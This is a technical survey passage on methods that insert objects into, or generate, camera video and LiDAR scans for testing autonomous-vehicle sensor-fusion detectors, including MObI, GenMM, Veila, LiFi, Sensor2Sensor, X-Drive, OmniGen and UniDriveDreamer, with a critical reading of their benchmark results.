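### Generating an object in both sensors

A 3D model library limits testers to the objects in it, and good models take time to make. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with a single photograph and a 3D box that marks where the object should go. The program projects the box into the camera image and the LiDAR range image and blanks out the area it covers in each. A diffusion model then fills both gaps together. At each denoising step, attention layers pass information both ways between the two images.

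MObI pastes the results back into the original recording. In the range image, it replaces a cell if the old point or the new one lies inside the 3D box. Because each cell holds only one distance, a point on the new object replaces whatever was behind it. MObI also generates the strength of each LiDAR return.

The model processes range images in compressed form, and it initially used a compressor trained on photographs. Compressing and restoring a range image this way misplaced object points by a median of about 45 centimetres. Buburuzan and colleagues reduced the error to 3.7 centimetres by rescaling the distances around each object, among other changes.

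In an object-replacement test on 200 nuScenes cars and pedestrians, MObI had an image FID of 9.0, compared with 10.1 for an image-only inpainting model and 15.3 for copy and paste (lower is better). Researchers still use copy and paste to train detectors, and more careful versions such as PointAugmenting use LiDAR to correct the pasted object's scale and occlusion. Buburuzan and colleagues consider these methods less useful for testing because the tester can't freely choose an object's position and heading.

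They also ran a kind of control that MultiTest lacks, in which they replaced 372 real objects with versions generated from photographs of the same objects at other moments. They ran BEVFusion with the real objects and with the generated ones. The heading errors below are converted from radians.

| Measure | Original objects | Generated replacements |
|---|---|---|
| AP for cars, whole scene | 0.885 | 0.878 |
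| AP for pedestrians, whole scene | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Position error, cars | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Position error, pedestrians | 0.10 m | 0.14 m |
| Heading error, cars | 1.4° | 9.2° |
| Heading error, pedestrians | 26° | 43° |

The nearly unchanged AP is weak evidence because most objects in each scene were still real. If one car in ten is generated, a detector that misses a tenth of the generated cars misses only 1% of all cars as a result. The position and heading errors cover only the objects that BEVFusion detected. Buburuzan and colleagues don't report how many of the 372 replacements it missed, the number a tester would need most.

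The rise in heading error could mean that most generated cars were turned slightly, or that about one in 23 faced backwards. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (Buburuzan, 2025), a bachelor's dissertation, describes a possible cause: MObI sometimes doesn't follow the box when the surroundings strongly suggest a more common placement. A tester might ask for a car standing across a lane and get one facing along it, which would make the label wrong.

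The dissertation also shows an edit in which an extra, unlabelled pedestrian appeared. Unfamiliar objects can also cause errors. When Buburuzan and colleagues gave MObI a picture of a horse, it produced a brown car.

### Inserting an object over time

MultiTest and MObI edit single moments, so neither can show how long a failure lasts. *GenMM* (Singh, Kulharia and colleagues, 2024) edits both video and LiDAR. It takes a photograph of an object and a series of 3D boxes that describe its path, then projects each box into the matching video frame. A diffusion model fills the marked areas, using layers that link the frames to keep the object's appearance stable. The researchers trained these layers on one-second clips of ten frames.

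The program inserts the object into the point cloud after inserting it into the images. One network outlines the object in each frame, and another estimates the relative depth of its pixels. The program uses nearby LiDAR points to convert these estimates to metres, then adjusts the scale so that the resulting surface fits inside the 3D box. It then gives a new distance to every LiDAR beam that would hit the surface.

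The program chooses the largest scale that fits, which could distort some objects. If the camera sees only the nearly flat rear of a car, this rule could stretch the surface towards the front of the box. Since the LiDAR surface comes from the video, any mistake in the object's generated shape also appears in that surface.

For objects inserted on new paths, GenMM had an FVD of 324, compared with 1,232 for an adapted version of AnimateDiff, a general video generator. To test the LiDAR step, Singh and colleagues removed real objects from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives, and compared the reconstructed points with the originals. The points on the objects were off by an average of 0.53 metres, but the average error over the whole scan was 4.4 millimetres because the edit left most points unchanged.

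GenMM's distances on the object were off by 2.5%, compared with the 15% that Mohamed and Huang measured for Depth Pro, although the data and networks differ. GenMM has the advantage of a known box and real LiDAR points around it.

GenMM treats every surface as opaque, so its windscreens reflect laser light like painted metal. It also does not model the strength of LiDAR returns, so a detector that uses return strength would need those values from another source. Singh and colleagues did not run a detector on the edited scenes, so it is unknown how many failures the method would cause or preserve.

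### Rare vehicles and newer methods

*MultiEditor* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed for vehicles that MObI may not have learned to insert, such as excavators and road rollers. It uses Gaussian splatting, as Theocharous and colleagues did for streets, to represent each vehicle as a set of soft-edged blobs. The program renders a picture and a depth map of the vehicle from the chosen angle, then pastes the picture into the camera image and the depth map into the LiDAR range image. Two linked diffusion models then blend them into the scene.

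The program uses the depth map to calculate which pixel matches each cell of the range image, whereas MObI must learn this match. The linking layers also use the pixels around the calculated one, so a small depth error doesn't break the match. Lu and colleagues report that adding their generated vehicles to the training data improved detection of rare classes. As with MultiTest, this result supports using the method for training more than using it as evidence of failures on the road.

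More recent insertion methods focus on video. *DriveWeaver* (2026) uses a vehicle's LiDAR points and planned path to guide the video generator. It generates widely spaced frames first, to fix the vehicle's appearance and lighting over the whole path. *Controllable Video Object Insertion via Multi-View Priors* (2026) uses several views of an object to keep it recognisable as the viewpoint changes. *InsertAnywhere* (2025) also generates the shadows and highlights the object causes around it.

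These methods could give trackers more realistic input, but they produce video without a matching LiDAR scan. DriveWeaver looks the easiest to extend to LiDAR, since it already has the vehicle's points and path. But those points are merged from several scans, so a tester would have to thin them out to what a single scan would record.

### Which failures can be transferred

Object insertion suits failures that depend on what an object is and where it is. Examples are a pedestrian half hidden by a van, an excavator at the edge of a lane, or a car at a distance and angle where the detector tends to misjudge its length. The tester can move the object a metre at a time to find where detection fails.

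Object insertion suits the failing images of Zarei and colleagues poorly, because it could carry over only the car and would leave behind the fog or foliage that misled the detector. Failures that depend on exact pixel values may also disappear when a program renders the object again.

Metamorphic testing still works when the environment changes, because the system can be expected to detect the same cars. DeepRoad, an early tool of this kind, changed the environment in driving scenes and looked for inconsistent behaviour. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to choose a rule that fits the weather, road and objects in a scene, then edits the camera image to match. For a fusion system, the tester would also have to change the LiDAR scan. Very dense fog may make a car undetectable to both sensors, in which case the rule that the same cars should be detected would no longer hold.

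For a combined case such as an excavator in fog, a tester could insert the excavator and then simulate fog in both the image and the point cloud. The simulation needs the distance to every surface. The tester knows the distances to the excavator's surfaces from inserting it, and the original LiDAR scan provides the distances for much of the rest of the street.

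## Creating LiDAR data from existing images and dashcam video

Inserting an object requires a recording with both a camera image and a LiDAR scan, but generated failure images and dashcam clips have no scan. The most direct way to create one is to train a diffusion model on real pairs of images and scans, then use it to generate a scan for the new image. The image gives the direction from the camera to each visible surface. The model has to infer the distances from what it learned in training and make up everything outside the picture.

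### A full scan from one image

Veila, the generator by Liu and colleagues, turns one forward-facing image into a range image that covers the full circle around the vehicle. Two pretrained networks process the picture first. One supplies features about what each region shows, such as a car or a road, and the other supplies features about depth. Each is more reliable in some regions than in others, so Veila estimates a confidence for both and takes a weighted average:

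F = (c_s F_s + c_d F_d) / (c_s + c_d)

F_s and F_d are the semantic and depth features of a region, and c_s and c_d are their confidences, between 0 and 1. If c_s is 0.9 and c_d is 0.3, the semantic features get three quarters of the weight.

Veila then has to match pixels to cells of the range image. Projecting a point into the image requires its distance, but early in denoising the distances are still mostly noise. The direction of each beam is known, so Veila samples several distances along the beam, projects these points into the image, and combines the image features at those locations, giving nearer points more weight.

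The camera in the earlier example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits half a metre below the LiDAR. A LiDAR beam pointing straight ahead and 2 degrees down matches image row 385 if it hits something 5 metres away, row 460 at 20 metres and row 472 at 40 metres. When Liu and colleagues removed this matching step, the semantic consistency between scan and image fell from 63.92 to 45.48, and the depth error rose from 0.24 to 0.34.

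Most of the LiDAR scan lies outside the camera image. If the example camera's image is 1,600 pixels wide, it covers 77 degrees, about a fifth of a full turn. Veila uses an attention layer to spread information from the visible part of the scan to the rest, so that a wall or kerb continues past the edge of the camera's view. Liu and colleagues scored the front and rear halves of the scans separately and compared them with scans from R2DM, a generator that uses no image. Lower scores are better.

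| Half of the scan | Score | Veila | R2DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | FPD | 4.81 | 11.57 |
| Front | MMD | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Rear | FPD | 7.57 | 12.52 |
| Rear | MMD | 2.19 | 2.37 |

Because these scores compare collections of scans, a generated scan with three plausible parked cars behind the vehicle can score well even if the real street there was empty. Adding front-left and front-right cameras raised semantic consistency on nuScenes from 53.77 to 58.69, but the cameras still didn't show what was behind the vehicle.

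### Synthetic weather in the benchmark

To test Veila in bad conditions, Liu and colleagues built KITTI-Weather, which combines real clear-weather pairs of images and LiDAR scans from KITTI with night, fog and snow versions of KITTI scenes. The images for these versions come from an image generator called DriveGEN, and the matching LiDAR data comes from Robo3D, a benchmark that simulates weather and other disturbances in recorded scans.

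Veila's FPD was 13.16 in clear weather, 16.31 at night, 17.57 in fog and 18.46 in snow. In fog, R2DM had a much worse FPD (30.27) but a better MMD (11.86, compared with Veila's 14.83). Veila's fog scores measure how closely its scans resemble Robo3D's simulated fog, so a good score doesn't show that they resemble scans from a real foggy street.

KITTI-Weather is still useful here because its weather images are synthetic, like the failing images a tester would want to convert. Liu and colleagues also show several pictures edited to remove or replace an object or change the weather, each with the new scan that Veila generated from it. A tester who compares the scans before and after such an edit should at least generate both from the same noise. Otherwise the part of the street that Veila invents may change too, and a fusion system could fail because of a car unrelated to the edit.

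### Guessing through an explicit layout

*LiDARDraft* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) first turns the image into a simple 3D model. It estimates the class and depth of every pixel, places the pixels in 3D and groups them into basic shapes, such as a box for a car, an ellipsoid for a tree and a plane for the road. It then casts simulated LiDAR rays at these shapes to produce a rough range image, and a diffusion model adds detail.

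This makes the generator's distance estimate visible and easy to change. If the program puts a car's box at 20 metres, a tester can move it to 25 metres, generate the scan again and see whether the fusion system still detects the car. A result that holds for every plausible distance is more reliable than one that depends on a single estimate.

However, a box keeps little of an object's shape. The diffusion model will probably turn the box into an ordinary car, even if the picture shows a car with a ladder sticking out of the back. An object that the segmentation network misses may not get its own shape. This is a serious problem for failing images, since a picture that misleads an object detector may also mislead a segmentation network.

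### Scans from six cameras

Cameras on all sides of a vehicle reduce how much of the scene the generator must fill in. *LiFi* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the six nuScenes cameras and Depth Anything 3, a network that estimates each pixel's depth and the uncertainty of that estimate.

LiFi creates one 3D point for each cell of the LiDAR range image, projects it into the cameras, and reads off the depth, uncertainty and colour there. If two cameras see the point, LiFi keeps the smaller depth. The uncertainty then controls how strongly each region's depth features influence the result. Six images of 1,600 by 900 pixels contain 8.6 million pixels, while the range image has only 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 cells, so projecting every pixel into the range image would be slow and would put many pixels in the same cell. It would also leave gaps far from the vehicle.

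Zhou and colleagues write that each LiDAR beam meets at most one pixel per camera image, but this is true only when the camera and the LiDAR are in the same place. In the example above, the matching pixel moved by 87 rows between a surface at 5 metres and one at 40 metres. The diffusion model can learn to correct part of this offset, but nearby objects may still receive features from the wrong part of the image.

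A second branch gives the model semantic features from all six images. During training, the program sometimes hides one branch or both, so that the model doesn't come to rely on only one. When generating a scan, it makes two noise estimates at every step, one with the images and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_without + w (ε_with − ε_without)

LiFi uses w = 6, so estimates of 0.2 without the images and 0.3 with them give 0.2 + 6 × 0.1 = 0.8. This makes the scan follow the images more closely, but it also gives a misleading image more influence.

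The table compares LiFi with two earlier generators on nuScenes. LiDM uses images mainly for semantic information. X-Drive, by Xie and colleagues, normally generates images and LiDAR together. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Generator | Chamfer distance | Depth alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| LiDM | 4.57 | 2.17 |
| X-Drive | 4.73 | 1.52 |
| LiFi | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The extra cameras explain only part of the improvement in Chamfer distance. With a single camera, LiFi scored 1.93, still less than half of LiDM's 4.57. X-Drive was at a disadvantage because it was not designed to work from images alone. The depth alignment score may also favour LiFi, because it relies on Depth Anything V2, the predecessor of the depth network that guides LiFi, and the two networks may share errors.

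### Errors that grow with distance

Zhou and colleagues also report Chamfer distances at different ranges from the LiDAR. The last column, which is calculated from their figures, is the square root of half the Chamfer distance. This gives a typical gap in metres between a point in one scan and the nearest point in the other.

| Distance from the LiDAR | Share of points | Chamfer distance (m²) | Typical gap |
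|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.2 m |
| 10–20 m | 23.7% | 0.94 | 0.7 m |
| 20–30 m | 9.3% | 4.13 | 1.4 m |
| 30–40 m | 3.9% | 12.06 | 2.5 m |
| Over 40 m | 2.3% | 32.82 | 4.1 m |

LiFi's good overall score therefore comes mostly from points within 10 metres of the vehicle, many of them on the road. The figures for the separate bands are probably somewhat too high, because a point that LiFi places at 41 metres instead of 39 is compared only with points in the wrong band. Weighted by share of points, the band figures average about 1.9, more than twice the score for whole scans. However, the nearest point may belong to a different object, so a car could be further out of place than the typical gap suggests.

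At 20 m/s, a vehicle covers 40 metres in two seconds, so it may need to start braking for a stopped car at this distance. A 4-metre error there matters more for the test than for the braking. It is well beyond the strictest matching limit in the nuScenes version of mAP, which is half a metre, and a fusion detector would have to reconcile an image that puts the car at 40 metres with a LiDAR scan that puts it at 44.

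Zhou and colleagues also used the generated scans to train BEVFusion, a fusion detector. Its mAP was 0.526, nearly the same as the 0.529 it reached with real LiDAR. BEVDet, which uses only cameras, reached 0.278. How strongly these results support the generated scans depends on whether the test scans were real or generated, which Zhou and colleagues don't specify. If they were real, the result shows that generated scans make good training data. If they were generated, the detector got its distances indirectly from the images, and the score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real LiDAR. Zhou and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't directly show that generated scans can support perception as well as real ones.

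LiFi generates each scan separately and has no mechanism for keeping a series consistent. Successive frames of real video still produced scans that agreed fairly well with each other. After correction for the vehicle's own motion, neighbouring scans had a Chamfer distance of 0.80, the lowest of five generators. This consistency came from the real video, so it could be lost if the input flickered.

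### Turning dashcam video into a vehicle recording

*Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of using ordinary video from a dashcam or phone. From one such video, the model, developed at Waymo, generates the eight camera views and roof LiDAR scan that a Waymo vehicle might have recorded in the same place. Dashcam owners are more likely to keep and share clips of crashes and near misses than of uneventful drives, so these videos contain many of the rare events testers need.

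Training such a model requires dashcam video and vehicle recordings of the same moments, and no large collection of such pairs exists. Wang and colleagues therefore generated the dashcam video artificially. They took about 100,000 recorded scenes of 10 seconds each, about 278 hours in total, and used Gaussian splatting to reconstruct them as soft-edged blobs. Cars move as rigid objects, while pedestrians can change shape. They then placed a virtual dashcam in each reconstructed scene and rendered its view.

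The virtual cameras take their lens properties from measured dashcams, with the focal length varied by up to about 5%. Their position depends on the type of vehicle. In a saloon car, for example, the camera sits 1.1 to 1.3 metres above the road and may tilt up or down by up to 10 degrees. The program also adjusts exposure and brightness.

Each training pair thus has an artificial dashcam view as input and the real vehicle recording as the target. This helps because the model learns to produce clean sensor data despite the blur and stray blobs in the renderings. But Wang and colleagues don't describe adding windscreen reflections, dirt or video compression, which are common in real dashcam footage. They hide random parts of the input during some of the training, so a user can later mask a watermark or the car's bonnet.

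The model has separate branches for images and LiDAR. The image branch processes the dashcam frame together with eight other views that start as noise. The LiDAR branch generates a range image with four values per cell: the distance, the return strength, how stretched the returning pulse was, and whether there was a return at all. The last value lets the model leave cells empty.

In each block of the network, an attention layer joins the features of both branches into one list and lets each item use information from all the others. If the image branch is forming a lorry on the left, the LiDAR branch can use those features to put points there, and the image branch can use LiDAR features in the same way. This exchange can help the two outputs agree, but unlike ray casting, it doesn't enforce a shared 3D scene.

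### Drift and its correction

Sensor2Sensor generates video one frame at a time. For frame t, it draws from the distribution

P(C_t, L_t | x_t, C_{t−1}, L_{t−1})

C_t stands for the eight images, L_t for the LiDAR scan and x_t for the current dashcam frame. The model also receives the images and scan it generated for the previous frame, which helps it keep a car's colour and shape consistent between frames.

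This makes errors accumulate, which researchers call drift. During ordinary training, the previous frame is always a real recording, but in use it is the model's own output, which contains small mistakes. The model has never learned to correct them, so it copies them into the next frame and adds new ones.

Without correction, small errors accumulate from frame to frame. Suppose each frame adds an error of 1 centimetre to the position of a wall. If the model carries over all of the previous error, the wall is 3 metres out of place after 300 frames. If it corrects 10% of the previous error at each frame and carries over the other 90%, the error levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 metres.

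Wang and colleagues adapted DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method originally meant for training robots and other agents to imitate an expert. They first train the model with real previous frames, then have it generate sequences of six frames. In a further round of training, they use these flawed frames as the previous frames but keep the real recording as the correct answer, so the model learns to produce a correct frame even when the previous one is slightly wrong. In a fifth of the cases, the model still receives the real previous frame. One such round was enough for satisfactory results.

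Even with the correction, Wang and colleagues report that drift remains a problem in sequences longer than about 30 seconds. Surfaces in the LiDAR scan shift slightly, and the sensors can appear to lose their calibration. This complicates fusion tests, because a system that fails in the fortieth second may be reacting to the drift rather than to the event in the video.

### What the Sensor2Sensor scores cover

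Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 real three-second sequences. They gave the model video from a camera on the vehicle's front-left bumper and compared its output with the other sensors' recordings. Lower is better for all the scores in the table.

| Score | Sensor2Sensor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance, LiDAR | 8.68 | 10.02 (X-Drive, adapted to use the input camera) |
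| FID, eight camera views | 6.47 | 6.20 (same model without LiDAR) |
| FVD, front view | 278.12 | 288.90 (without drift training) |
| FID, front-view video | 21.54 | 24.65 (without drift training) |

The Chamfer distance is 13% lower than X-Drive's. It can't be compared with LiFi's 0.83, because the sensors and datasets differ, LiFi had six input images, and Zhou and colleagues measured only within 50 metres. Generating LiDAR as well as images slightly worsened the images, raising their FID from 6.20 to 6.47, but this was still better than X-Drive's 8.30.

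The drift training lowered FVD by less than 4%. Drift has little time to build up in three-second sequences, so the benefit may be larger in longer videos, but Wang and colleagues give no scores for these. They also computed the video scores only for the front view, so it is unclear how much the training stabilises the side and rear views or the LiDAR scans, where the input video offers less guidance.

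A bumper camera on a Waymo vehicle also differs from a dashcam in its position and in having an exactly known calibration. Real dashcam and internet videos had no LiDAR data to compare with, so Wang and colleagues asked 26 people to rank the results of three methods for realism and agreement with the input. The third method was a version of Sensor2Sensor that feeds in the dashcam frame differently. Random ranking would put each method first a third of the time.

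| Source of the video | Sensor2Sensor's images ranked first | Sensor2Sensor's LiDAR ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Dashcam | 83.5% | 68.1% |
| Internet | 84.6% | 58.5% |

All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 260, so each probably comes from 26 people ranking results for only 10 inputs. The preference is clear for the images and weaker for LiDAR. People can see whether a car in a point cloud has a sensible shape and roughly matches the picture, but not whether it should be at 30 metres or 35. The study also compares generated data only with other generated data.

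Finally, Wang and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on real and generated LiDAR, and compared real and generated images using a network that labels image regions. They show examples with similar results and conclude that the generated data closely matches real data, but they don't report how often the results agreed. The 1,000 test sequences include real LiDAR, so they could have counted the vehicles that the detector found in both scans, only in the real one, or only in the generated one. A tester would need the last two counts. Waymo's newer simulator, the Waymo World Model, also converts dashcam and phone video, but the company published no benchmark results with its announcement, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

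### Detecting the generator's guess

A generator produces a LiDAR scan from the camera image and what it learned from other streets, whereas a real LiDAR measures the street independently of the camera. Generated scans therefore give weaker evidence about whether LiDAR would have made up for a camera's mistake.

Suppose a camera detector misses 10% of pedestrians and a detector on real LiDAR independently misses 10%, so both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. If generated scans replace the real ones, and the generator also has trouble recognising the pedestrians that the camera detector misses, it might leave out half of them. Both detectors would then miss the same pedestrian at least 5% of the time, and the test would make fusion look at least five times worse than it is.

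The opposite error is also possible. A generator that has learned where pedestrians usually stand may put a clear human shape in the LiDAR data where the image shows only a smudge. The LiDAR detector then finds the pedestrian easily, and the tester concludes that LiDAR solves the problem, even though a real sensor might have recorded only four weak points from a dark coat.

Generators do invent objects. When Wei and colleagues gave LiDM a picture of an empty road, it generated vehicles on it. In a second example, it reproduced the cars in the picture but added others. The team chose these examples to show the advantages of their own method, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are. The invented vehicles appeared within the camera's view, where the picture should have ruled them out. A picture can't rule out invented objects behind the camera or behind a parked van, because it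 doesn't show those areas.

A tester can measure part of this uncertainty by generating, say, 20 scans from the same image with different starting noise. If the LiDAR detector finds the pedestrian in 11 of them, the result depends on the generator's random choices. If it finds the pedestrian in all 20, the generator is consistent but may be making the same mistake each time, which only real scans can reveal. It would also help to score only objects that appear in the input image and are within the distance at which the generator has proved accurate, which might be 20 metres for LiFi.

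### Real footage and synthetic failing images

Real footage is a better input than generated footage because each car in it was at a definite distance from the camera, even though nobody measured it. The LiDAR generator's distances can therefore be right or wrong, and successive frames help narrow them down. For instance, if a clip shows a car passing a lamp post, their sizes and changing positions limit how far away both can be.

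However, Sensor2Sensor replaces the original image. If a detector misses a cyclist in a dashcam frame because of a reflection on the windscreen, the generated front view may show the cyclist without the reflection. A tester would have to run the detector on both versions to check whether it still misses the cyclist. Veila and LiFi add a LiDAR scan and leave the image unchanged, so they preserve the original failure.

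That makes them better suited to the failing images of Zarei and colleagues, but a synthetic street has no true distances to recover. Synthetic images also differ from the real ones the generator learned from, especially when a car with a crisp outline appears in thick fog. LiFi would lose much of its accuracy too, since only one of its six cameras would have an image. Making a video first and then using Sensor2Sensor would combine the errors of two generators.

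Zarei and colleagues' method allows one useful check because it keeps the car's pixels the same in every image. If neither the camera nor the car has moved, the distance between them is the same. A tester could generate a scan for the same car in fog, at night and in front of trees, and compare where the car's points end up. If the car moves from 18 to 26 metres when only the background changes, the generator is inferring the distance from the invented surroundings, and a fusion result from that scan should not count as a failure of the vehicle's sensors.

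## Generating video and LiDAR together

Generating a LiDAR scan from a finished picture requires guessing distances. Joint generators avoid some of this guesswork because the user first describes the scene in 3D, including how far away each car is, and the model produces both the camera images and the LiDAR data from that description. How well the two outputs agree depends on how the model links them.

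### One layout in two views

The description usually combines a layout with text. The layout contains a 3D box for each vehicle and pedestrian, and often a map of the lanes. The text gives the weather and time of day.

Suppose the layout contains a car 20 metres straight ahead. With the earlier focal length of 1,000 pixels, its rear covers 100 by 75 pixels in the image. If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the road, with 1,024 columns around the full circle and 32 beams spread over 40 degrees, the rear fills about 16 columns and 3 rows of the range image. Each of these roughly 50 cells should hold a distance of about 20 metres. If the tester moves the car's box back to 25 metres, its rear should shrink to 80 by 60 pixels in the image and about 13 columns in the range image, and the distances should rise to 25 metres.

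The car's bounding box sets its position and size but not its exact shape, and walls and trees usually have no box. Separate video and LiDAR generators could therefore follow the same layout and still contradict each other. For example, the video might show a brick wall behind the car where the LiDAR shows open ground. Links between the two outputs are meant to prevent this.

### Exchanging features between two generators

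X-Drive, by Xie and colleagues, pairs a diffusion model for six camera images with another for the range image. It converts the eight corners of each box into pixel positions and depths for the cameras, and into distances and angles for the LiDAR. The two diffusion models start from noise and remove it in parallel, each using the other's internal features.

X-Drive, like Veila, projects several points along each LiDAR beam into the camera image to find matching features before the distances are known. The points fall on a line called an epipolar line, and an attention layer learns which features along it to use. Unlike Veila, X-Drive also projects points along each camera pixel's line of sight into the LiDAR view, because the beam that matches a pixel depends on the distance to the surface. If the camera sits half a metre below the LiDAR, a pixel 50 rows below the image centre matches a beam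 8.5 degrees below the horizontal for a surface 5 metres away, 4.3 degrees for one at 20 metres, and 3.6 degrees for one at 40 metres.

Xie and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time to see what each contributes, using shorter training than for their main results. The table gives the depth alignment score, which is lower when the LiDAR depths fit the images better.

| Version of X-Drive | Depth alignment score |
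|---|---|
| Complete model | 1.67 |
| Without text prompts | 1.73 |
| Without 3D boxes | 1.76 |
| Without feature exchange | 1.95 |
| Features averaged along each line | 2.23 |

Removing the feature exchange did more harm than removing the boxes. Averaging all the features along a line was even worse, so exchanging features helps only if the model finds the right ones.

The difference between 1.67 and 1.95 measures the effect of the exchange more fairly than the comparison with separate generators, which scored 2.32. The separate LiDAR generator, RangeLDM, can't follow 3D boxes, so it had no information about where the image generator was placing cars.

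X-Drive generates single moments, not video, and its images are only 400 by 224 pixels. A pedestrian who is 17 pixels wide in a 1,600-pixel-wide image would be about 4 pixels wide in an X-Drive image, so a detector could easily miss the pedestrian because of the resolution alone.

Xie and colleagues also ran a fusion detector, SparseFusion, on their generated images paired with the real nuScenes LiDAR scans. Its mAP was 65.4, compared with 70.5 on real images. The real scans may have made up for flaws in the images, and the test doesn't show how the detector would respond to X-Drive's own LiDAR data.

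### Passing the video on to the LiDAR

*Genesis* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates video and a series of LiDAR scans. The video and LiDAR branches receive the same layout and the same captions, which a vision-language model writes. The layout includes lanes, vehicle boxes and the positions of pedestrians' joints, and is projected into each of the six camera views.

The LiDAR branch also receives the output of the video branch. The program converts the generated images into a grid of features seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view, and adds it to the layout. If the video branch draws a van slightly outside its box, the LiDAR branch can put the van's points in the same wrong place. But the LiDAR branch can't correct the video, because it sends nothing back to the video branch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniDriveDreamer* that this one-way design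 weakens the agreement between the sensors.

The results of Guo and colleagues don't show that the link helps. They measured the Chamfer distance between generated and real scans one second into the sequence. It was 0.661 without image features and 0.668 with them, which is slightly worse. It fell to 0.634 only when the model also received a first frame. The researchers write that leaving out the image features made the scans worse, but their table shows the opposite. The features may still make the scans fit the generated video better, but Chamfer distance to a real scan can't measure that, and the researchers report no score for it.

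*HelloWorld* (2026) describes another one-way system. It generates video for seven cameras, increases the resolution, and then generates LiDAR distances and return strengths from the images. Because the system takes the vehicle's path and the scene layout as separate inputs, a tester could keep the traffic the same and move the vehicle half a lane to the left to see whether a missed cyclist depends on the viewing angle. But the path is fixed in advance, so this would not be a closed-loop test.

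One-way generation also suits a tester who already has a failing video and wants a matching LiDAR scan. As with Veila and LiFi, the drawback is that the scan partly repeats what the generator inferred from the images.

### One scene for both sensors

*OmniGen* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) links the sensors more tightly. It generates a single bird's-eye-view grid of features, expands it into 3D cells, and computes both the camera images and the LiDAR scan from those cells.

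For each pixel or LiDAR beam, the program follows a ray through the cells and samples 192 points along it. A network estimates a number αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each point, which is high where the ray is likely to hit a surface. The weight of a point and the distance D for the whole ray are

wᵢ = αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

D = Σ wᵢ tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the distance to point i. Suppose the only points that matter are at 19, 20 and 21 metres, with α values of 0.1, 0.8 and 1. Their weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18, so D is 20.08 metres. For a camera, the program uses the same kind of weights to average the features along the ray, and another network turns the result into colours.

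Because the model generates the image and the LiDAR scan from the same cells, it is very unlikely to put a car at 20 metres in the scan and at 30 metres in the image. A tester can also change a sensor's position or optics after generating the scene, for example to check whether a LiDAR mounted higher would have detected a pedestrian behind a parked car.

The cells are coarse, at 0.6 metres long and wide and 1.6 metres high, so a standing pedestrian may fit into one or two of them. Separate networks add the finer detail for each sensor, so this detail may not match between the camera images and the LiDAR. The images are also less realistic than those of some camera-only generators, with an FID of 21.01 compared with 16.20 for MagicDrive. Tang and colleagues present only single frames, although they say their code could support video.

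UniDriveDreamer compresses camera videos and LiDAR range images separately, without a common 3D grid. It then cuts both into small pieces called tokens and puts them all in one list. A transformer, a network built from attention layers, processes the list, so information can pass between camera and LiDAR tokens. The program draws the layout's boxes and lane lines once for each sensor, in different colours for the camera views and as distances for the range image.

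The numbers in compressed LiDAR data have a different average and spread from those in compressed video. Zhao and colleagues rescale them before combining the two:

z′ = σ_C (z − μ_L)/σ_L + μ_C

Here, μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the LiDAR data, and μ_C and σ_C are those of the video. If the LiDAR values average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and the video values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a LiDAR value of 6 becomes 1. In the researchers' example pictures, the LiDAR points fit the images better with this rescaling, but the researchers don't measure the improvement.

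OmniGen's camera and LiDAR outputs agree on distance largely because of how it renders a scene, whereas UniDriveDreamer and X-Drive have to learn that agreement from examples. This difference could matter for unusual scenes, which have few training examples. UniDriveDreamer, however, produces 17-frame videos with much better realism scores. It does not generate return strengths, so a fusion system that uses them would need values from another source or would have to be retrained without them.

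### Detector gains as a measure of agreement

Tang and colleagues write that no direct measure of agreement between sensors exists, although two such measures, modality consistency and the depth alignment score, date from 2024. They test agreement indirectly by adding generated data to the training set of the fusion detector BEVFusion. Adding data from OmniGen raised the detector's mAP from 68.5 to 70.1, while adding images from MagicDrive and scans from RangeLDM lowered it to 68.1.

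Poor agreement between those images and scans could explain the drop, but so could wrong labels. If RangeLDM ignored the boxes in the layout, it would place cars where the training labels had none. That would harm even a detector that used only LiDAR.

The Genesis results also suggest that detector gains are a poor measure of how well the generated video and LiDAR agree. When Guo and colleagues added both kinds of generated data to BEVFusion's training, its mAP rose by 0.91 points, from 66.87 to 67.78. Adding only generated LiDAR data raised it by 0.82 points, and adding only generated images raised it by 0.22. Adding both was therefore barely better than adding LiDAR alone.

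### Why the scores cannot be ranked

FVD, the realism score for video, depends heavily on what the generator receives. Genesis scored 83.10 with the layout and captions, and 16.95 when it also received the first frame of the real video. That frame already shows the street, the lighting and most of the cars, so the model mainly has to continue the scene.

Scores also depend on the data. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator MagicDriveV2 on their own recordings and measured an FVD of 346.1. Guo and colleagues list 94.84 for MagicDriveV2 on nuScenes. These scores for the same design differ by a factor of more than three, which is far more than the difference between Genesis and UniDriveDreamer.

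| Model | Test data | Real first frame given | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | nuScenes, 16 frames | No | 83.10 |
| Genesis | nuScenes, 16 frames | Yes | 16.95 |
| UniDriveDreamer | nuScenes, 17 frames | Yes | 11.44 |
| M4World | Own recordings, 10 seconds | No | 288.7 |

The two nuScenes results that use a first frame are the closest to a fair comparison, but their video lengths differ slightly and their image resolutions may also differ. Zhao and colleagues list MagicDriveV2's 94.84 beside their own 11.44 without noting that MagicDriveV2 had no first frame. For a tester who wants to create a new scene from a layout, Genesis's 83.10 is more relevant than its 16.95.

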